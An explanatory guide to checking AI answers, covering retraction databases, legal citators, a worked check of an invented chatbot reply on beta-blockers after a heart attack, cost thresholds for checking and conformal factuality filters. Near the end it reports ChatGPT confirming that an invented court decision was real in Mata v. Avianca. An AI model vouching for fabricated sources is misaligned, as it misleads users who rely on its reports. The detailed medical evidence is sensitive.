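A status check uses a register, which is a list that someone keeps up to date. For papers, the main one is the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, the organization that registers identifiers for most journal articles, distributes it free of charge. A reader or a program can use it in four steps:

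1. Find the paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, on the publisher's page. Titles are less reliable because databases treat hyphens and Greek letters differently.
2. Search for the DOI in the database, or for a medical paper in PubMed, which also lists retraction notices. Some journals give the notice a DOI of its own, so the search has to use the one for the original paper.
3. Read the type of entry. The database also covers papers with expressions of concern, and not every paper in it is retracted.
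4. Read the date and the reason. Plagiarism or duplicate publication may leave the finding intact, while fabricated data leaves it without support.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) shows that looking up a paper's retraction status works much better than relying on a model's memory. Gracia took 400 papers from the Retraction Watch database, all retracted at least two years earlier, and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of research. OpenAlex contained 397 of them and marked 392 of those (98.7%) as retracted. The open models in Thelwall's test recognized 12 to 18% of much better-known retractions.

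The 98.7% measures how reliably a retraction passes from one register to another. OpenAlex takes its retraction data from Retraction Watch, so the figure doesn't account for retractions missing from both.

Models are unlikely to learn from ordinary training text that a paper has been retracted. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers and doesn't mention the retraction for 79% of them. Researchers also keep citing such papers. Of the 397 in OpenAlex, 53% were cited by a work published a year or more after the retraction.

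Gracia also tested whether models use status information when they have it. The test used 59 passages of EU law that contained serious mistakes when first published, such as the wrong deadline or authority. The EU later issued official corrections. Five models saw the original and corrected versions side by side and had to choose the one that applies. They chose correctly 53% of the time, close to chance, and naming the law didn't help. The four larger models mostly chose whichever version came second.

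When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly in 99 to 100% of cases. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so in 65%. The test was easy because the label nearly gives away the answer, but a register provides the same kind of label. The result agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models handled an old document correctly once they were told in the prompt when it had stopped applying.

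Gracia's results call for some caution because an AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and judged the answers with only limited human review, and because Gracia co-founded a company that is developing the measuring tool. The side-by-side result is less affected by these concerns, since the models only had to answer A or B.

Law and science differ in what a change of status means and in how easy it is to look up.

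| | Court decisions | Statutes | Journal papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the status | A later court | The legislature | The journal |
| Where to look | A citator | Dated versions of the text | Retraction databases |
| Cost of looking | Usually a subscription | Often free | Free |
| Proper use of the old source | Points the later court left standing | Events that the old version governs | Discussing the paper's history, not supporting a claim |

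A developer can build the lookup into an assistant so that software checks every source before the user sees the answer. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend this approach because nobody can simply delete a retracted paper from a trained model.

### Where registers fail

Registers depend on people's judgment, and in law those judgments often differ. In 2018, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined how Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite treated 73 federal appeals court decisions from January 1984. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, at least one of the three had reported negative treatment in 357 later opinions, but in 85% of these the three did not all agree that the treatment was negative. Filevine sells a competing product, but Niedringhaus (2019), who has no such interest, called the result "a stunning assessment" in *Is it a “Good” Case?*.

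Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and that BCite did so for more than two-thirds. Most of these treatments were mild. Of the 239 opinions that Demir and Canbaz later reused, 156 had a label such as "distinguished" and only 30 treated the earlier case as invalid. The 85% figure could therefore understate how well the citators handle overruled cases, although Hellyer found serious errors in all three.

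A citator can also miss an overruling that no court has announced. If a court contradicts an earlier case without citing it, editors have no citation to label. Citators have a label for implied overruling, but it applies only once a later opinion points out the conflict. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that Filevine has launched a tool meant to find such conflicts.

Legislation can have the same gap, although some registers fill it. EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law, records when one act implicitly repeals another or makes it obsolete. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, used these records to write 1,127 questions about how EU acts affect each other. They found that models struggled to judge when a legal text they were given was misleading. Germany has no official, machine-readable database of old statute versions, so the Munich researchers had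 to use a private website.

For scientific papers, the main weakness of searching for retractions is delay. A small French study that promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 appeared in March 2020, and scientists criticized it within weeks. The journal did not retract it until December 2024, so a search would have found no retraction for more than four years. An expression of concern can warn readers earlier if the journal issues one.

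A retraction can also make a finding look weaker than it is. In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because of mistakes in how the researchers assigned participants to groups. It published a new analysis the same day, with similar results and more cautious wording. A program that checks only whether a paper was retracted would discard the finding instead of pointing the user to the new analysis.

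Even a register can be temporarily wrong about what exists. In 2023, a judge attached an AI-invented case, *Varghese*, to a court order about the lawyers who had cited it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis then added the text of the fake case to their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed it within a few days.

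## Checking one answer before acting on it

Each of these methods catches some errors and misses others, so a reader needs an order in which to apply them. Suppose a woman who had a heart attack two years ago still takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. It makes her tired, and she asks a chatbot whether she still needs it. The following reply is invented:

> Yes. Everyone who has had a heart attack should take a beta-blocker long term. Randomized trials show that these drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack by about a quarter. European and American guidelines therefore recommend them for all patients, and stopping raises the risk of another heart attack.

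Ahmed and colleagues list this advice for patients whose hearts still pump normally among the standard recommendations that authorities later withdrew or narrowed. Doctors followed it for decades, so a model could plausibly repeat it. Checking the reply can help the woman prepare to talk with her doctor, but she shouldn't stop the drug on her own, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

### Split the answer and mark the claims that matter

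The reply makes four claims:

- Everyone who has had a heart attack should take a beta-blocker long term.
- Randomized trials show that beta-blockers reduce deaths by about a quarter.
- European and American guidelines recommend them for all patients.
- Stopping raises the risk of another heart attack.

A claim matters to a decision when the person would act differently if it were false. The woman's decision depends on the advice, on what guidelines now recommend and on what happens to people who stop. The exact size of the benefit in the trials matters less, because she would probably act the same if it were a fifth instead of a quarter.

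Splitting can't reveal what the reply left out, so she should also ask which patients would need a different answer. That question leads her to the ejection fraction, which the reply doesn't mention. The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Doctors usually call 50% or more preserved and 40% or less reduced.

Someone with only a chat window can do all this by hand, or ask the model to list the claims and compare that list with the reply. A team with access to the model can automatically split thousands of answers into claims and score each claim using repeated sampling or the model's hidden states. Those scores might not flag the old advice in this reply, because decades of medical text repeat it and a model may give it every time.

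### Ask how fast each claim could change

The result of a finished trial stays the same unless a journal corrects or retracts it. Guidelines change every few years, the balance of evidence can shift at any time, and the woman's ejection fraction may have changed since her heart attack.

A long period without change is only weak evidence that medical advice is still current. According to *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes*, doctors have routinely prescribed beta-blockers after heart attacks since the 1980s. An estimate based on the first 40 years would have put the yearly chance of a change very low, but three large trials and two pooled analyses then appeared between 2024 and November 2025.

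Models are also most likely to miss recent changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical advice that had changed. All did very well on changes that were years old. Accuracy on recent changes was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

Someone using a chat model can ask it when the main guideline last changed and which large trials have appeared since, then use the reply as a list of things to look up. A team can sort claims by type and run a search on those that can change over time. If the team can check only a fixed number of claims, it can rank them by how likely they are to have changed.

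### Find the current guidance and its status

A search for the American guideline on acute coronary syndromes (ACS), meaning heart attacks and closely related emergencies, may return a copy on a hospital's website. One such copy is *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (2025), from the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA). To confirm the guideline's status, the reader can look up its official PubMed record, which names the 2013 and 2014 guidelines whose evidence it updates. An answer that cites either of those relies on an old version.

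Two reviews compare the guidelines: *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026).

| Guideline | Advice on beta-blockers |
|---|---|
| European, acute coronary syndromes, 2023 | Recommended if the ejection fraction is 40% or less; "should be considered" for all other patients |
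| American, chronic coronary disease, 2023 | After a year, it may be reasonable to reassess the need if the ejection fraction is above 50% and there is no other reason for the drug |
| American, acute coronary syndromes, 2025 | Start within 24 hours unless there is a reason not to; the best duration is unclear if the ejection fraction is preserved |
| European, heart failure, 2026 | Recommended below 50% for patients with heart failure or its early stage without symptoms |

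The European heart failure guideline also changed the definition of "reduced" ejection fraction from 40% or less to below 50%. The sentence "beta-blockers are recommended for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction" therefore now covers more patients, although its wording is the same. A reader looking only at guidelines on heart attacks could easily miss this change. The title of the American College of Cardiology's news item, *ESC Releases New Guidelines For Cardiac Rehab, CKD and HF* (2026), mentions only cardiac rehabilitation, kidney disease and heart failure.

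A guideline can be current and still lag behind the evidence. Cosentino and colleagues noted in September 2026 that guidelines did not yet reflect the two large trials of 2025. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should stop recommending routine long-term beta-blockers for patients with a preserved ejection fraction and no other reason to take them. Jernberg helped run one of the trials, so this view is informed but not neutral. The reader should therefore also search for trials and pooled analyses published after the guideline.

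Anyone can search PubMed for free. A team can connect the assistant to registers of retracted papers and to a document store that records when each recommendation applies.

### Compare the patients and the wording

Evidence supports the claim about a quarter fewer deaths. In one early trial, 7.2% of patients taking propranolol died, compared with 9.8% of those on a placebo, a reduction of 26%. But researchers ran that trial before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed statins. It also provides little evidence about lifelong treatment, because average follow-up in the early trials was rarely much more than a year.

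The newer trials enrolled patients who had received modern care. Each compared a beta-blocker with no beta-blocker over a median follow-up of about three and a half years. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a value below 1 favors the drug.

| | REDUCE-AMI (2024) | REBOOT (2025) | BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,020 | 8,438 | 5,574 |
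| Ejection fraction | 50% or more | Above 40% | 40% or more |
| Events counted | Death, heart attack | Death, heart attack, hospital stay for heart failure | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned artery procedure, dangerous heart rhythm |
| Had an event, with drug | 7.9% | 7.5% | 14.2% |
| Had an event, without drug | 8.3% | 7.3% | 16.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

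BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which combined a Norwegian and a Danish trial, is the only one that found a benefit. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* attributes much of the disagreement to the wider range of events that BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted. Death rates were almost equal with and without beta blockers (4.2% and 4.4%), and the benefit came mainly from fewer new heart attacks (5.0% and 6.7%).

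*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* offers two further explanations. Fewer patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK took other protective drugs, which left more risk for a beta-blocker to reduce. More of its patients also had an ejection fraction of 40 to 49%, but this difference was small (roughly 15% compared with 12% in REBOOT) and probably explains little.

Pooling the patients by ejection fraction makes the results clearer. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) combined 17,801 patients from five trials, all with an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no other reason to take the drug. Of those assigned to a beta-blocker, 8.1% died or had a heart attack or heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.07, so a small benefit remains possible. In a separate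 analysis of 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction of 40 to 49%, the rates were 10.7% for those assigned to a beta-blocker and 14.4% for the others.

Even a good review can contain an error that readers can find only by checking the original source. Cosentino and colleagues give 8.3% as the rate for patients who took the drug, but in the original source it is the rate for patients who didn't. The error is harmless here because the two rates are so close.

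The reply overstates both how strong the guidelines' recommendations are and what they cover. The European guideline on heart attacks uses the phrase "should be considered" for patients above 40%, which is weaker than "recommend". The American guideline firmly recommends starting the drug early, but that isn't a recommendation to take it for life.

The claim about stopping is also too strong. Two trials tested stopping in stable patients with an ejection fraction of about 40% or more. In ABYSS, patients who stopped were more likely than those who continued to die, have a heart attack or stroke, or be hospitalized for heart problems (hazard ratio 1.16). SMART-DECISION found that stopping was not worse than continuing by more than an acceptable margin. When researchers pooled the two trials and counted only deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure, the hazard ratio was 1.01,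 with an interval from 0.83 to 1.23.

Someone using a chat window can open each abstract and look for the patients, the comparison and the verb. A team can automate a first pass with small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such models matched or outperformed larger language models asked for a confidence score, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

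### Rewrite each claim with its date and support

| Claim in the reply | Rewritten, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone should take a beta-blocker long term | Guidelines recommend one if the ejection fraction is 40% or less. At 40 to 49%, a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients suggests a benefit. At 50% or more, with no other reason for the drug, five trials found none over about 3.6 years. |
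| Trials show a quarter fewer deaths | A trial from before modern treatment found 26% fewer deaths with propranolol. |
| Guidelines recommend them for all | The 2023 European guideline says they "should be considered" for all. The 2025 American one recommends an early start and calls the best duration unclear for patients with a preserved ejection fraction. |
| Stopping raises the risk of another heart attack | Two trials of stopping in stable patients gave different results. Pooled, they showed no clear increase in deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure combined. |

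The woman can now ask her doctor what her latest ejection fraction is and whether she has another reason to take the drug, such as angina or an irregular heartbeat. A chatbot can help her word the questions, but she should compare its version with her notes in case it leaves out a condition. A team can store each rewritten claim with its source and a date for the next check.

### When a check is worth its cost

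Nobody can check every claim this thoroughly. A simple rule is to check a claim when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is the probability that the claim is right, L is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c is the effort of checking it, in the same units as L. The reader can leave the claim unchecked only if p is at least 1 − c/L.

Suppose a check costs $20, including the value of the time it takes, and an error costs $5,000. Checking is worthwhile below a confidence threshold of 1 − 20/5,000, or 99.6%. At 99% confidence, the expected loss from not checking is 0.01 × $5,000 = $50, so the $20 check is still worth it.

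| Cost of an error | Leave unchecked only above |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20% |
| 200 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 99.98% |

The rule assumes that a check always finds the error and prevents the whole loss. If a check finds only half of all errors, it is worth half as much, and the threshold falls to 99.2%. One check can cover several claims, as a single guideline page does here, so each claim takes less effort to check.

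The harm from an error depends on who acts on the claim. A patient with a normal ejection fraction who takes an unnecessary beta-blocker may have tiredness and dizziness for years, while a patient with an ejection fraction of 30% who wrongly stops taking one may die.

A model's stated confidence of 99.6% doesn't justify skipping a check unless someone has tested how often its claims are right at that level. Even if a tester checked 750 claims above some confidence score and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.4%. For high-stakes decisions, the rule therefore means checking nearly every claim that matters.

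### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

When the stakes are lower, a threshold can save a lot of work. A hospital pharmacy could collect 400 claims from real answers about its own drugs and have pharmacists check each one against current sources, labeling it right or wrong. It could then sort half of the claims by the model's score and choose the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate.

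The second half shows whether the cutoff works, because the cutoff that looks best in the first half may do so partly by chance. Small samples still leave a lot of uncertainty. If 100 claims in the second half score above the cutoff and two are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

Conformal methods choose the cutoff in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applied them to text by removing unreliable claims from an answer until it meets a target error rate. The procedure, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

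1. Collect n answers, split them into claims, score each claim and label it right or wrong.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff at which every claim scoring above it is right. If the claims score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 and only the one at 0.60 is wrong, the cutoff is 0.60.
3. Sort the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of answers that may contain an error.
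4. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above that cutoff.

With 99 answers and α = 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the team uses the 90th cutoff. This guarantees at least a 90% probability that all the claims left in a new answer are right. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a higher cutoff that removes more true claims.

A filter with a strict target may remove every claim, since an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Chen and colleagues found that filters set to high levels often produced empty or uninformative answers. A target of 99.6% also requires at least 249 labelled answers. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the filter has to remove every claim.

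Like a recalibrated confidence score, the guarantee is an average over many answers and may not hold for a particular kind of question.

### Why changing facts break the guarantee

The mathematics assumes that the labelled answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning they could have come in any order from the same source. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. When they set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

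Setting the cutoff on data with enough false claims restored the target but left many more answers empty. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. Tests that calibrated and ran them with the same settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be once the settings changed.

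Neither study tested facts that change over time, but such facts violate the same assumption. Suppose a team labelled its examples in 2023 and marked "patients with a preserved ejection fraction benefit from long-term beta-blockers" as right. In 2026 the model gives the claim the same high score, so the filter keeps it, although the evidence now suggests otherwise. If 92 of 100 filtered answers were fully correct at first and a tenth of those have since become outdated, about 83 are still correct.

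The team can relabel its examples against current sources and recalculate the cutoff. It can also treat fast-changing claims separately, so that they don't raise the cutoff for stable ones. Some conformal methods adjust the cutoff as errors are discovered, but they can't correct for a change in advice that nobody notices for two years until someone finds it.

### Whether people check

Most people rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in about 1% of visits. Many of those summaries probably didn't need checking, so the figure doesn't show how people behave when a mistake would have serious consequences.

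Experts also rely on wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced group 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that a supporting quotation can make a wrong answer even more persuasive.

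Asking a model whether its own answer is true is not a reliable check. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, an invented decision, was real, and the reply was yes. A search of a legal database would have shown that the decision didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### Professional duties to verify

Courts have mostly applied lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. A lawyer can breach this duty by citing an overruled case as well as an invented one. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the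 results against authoritative sources before using them in their work.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. This resembles the cost rule, since a summary for a lawyer's own notes needs less review than a citation in a brief. But the opinion doesn't set a confidence level above which a lawyer may skip the check.

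Medical bodies focus more on who is responsible for the decision. The US Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to explain why they followed one. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. A doctor who kept the woman on a beta-blocker would therefore need a reason that applies to her, such as her ejection fraction or angina.
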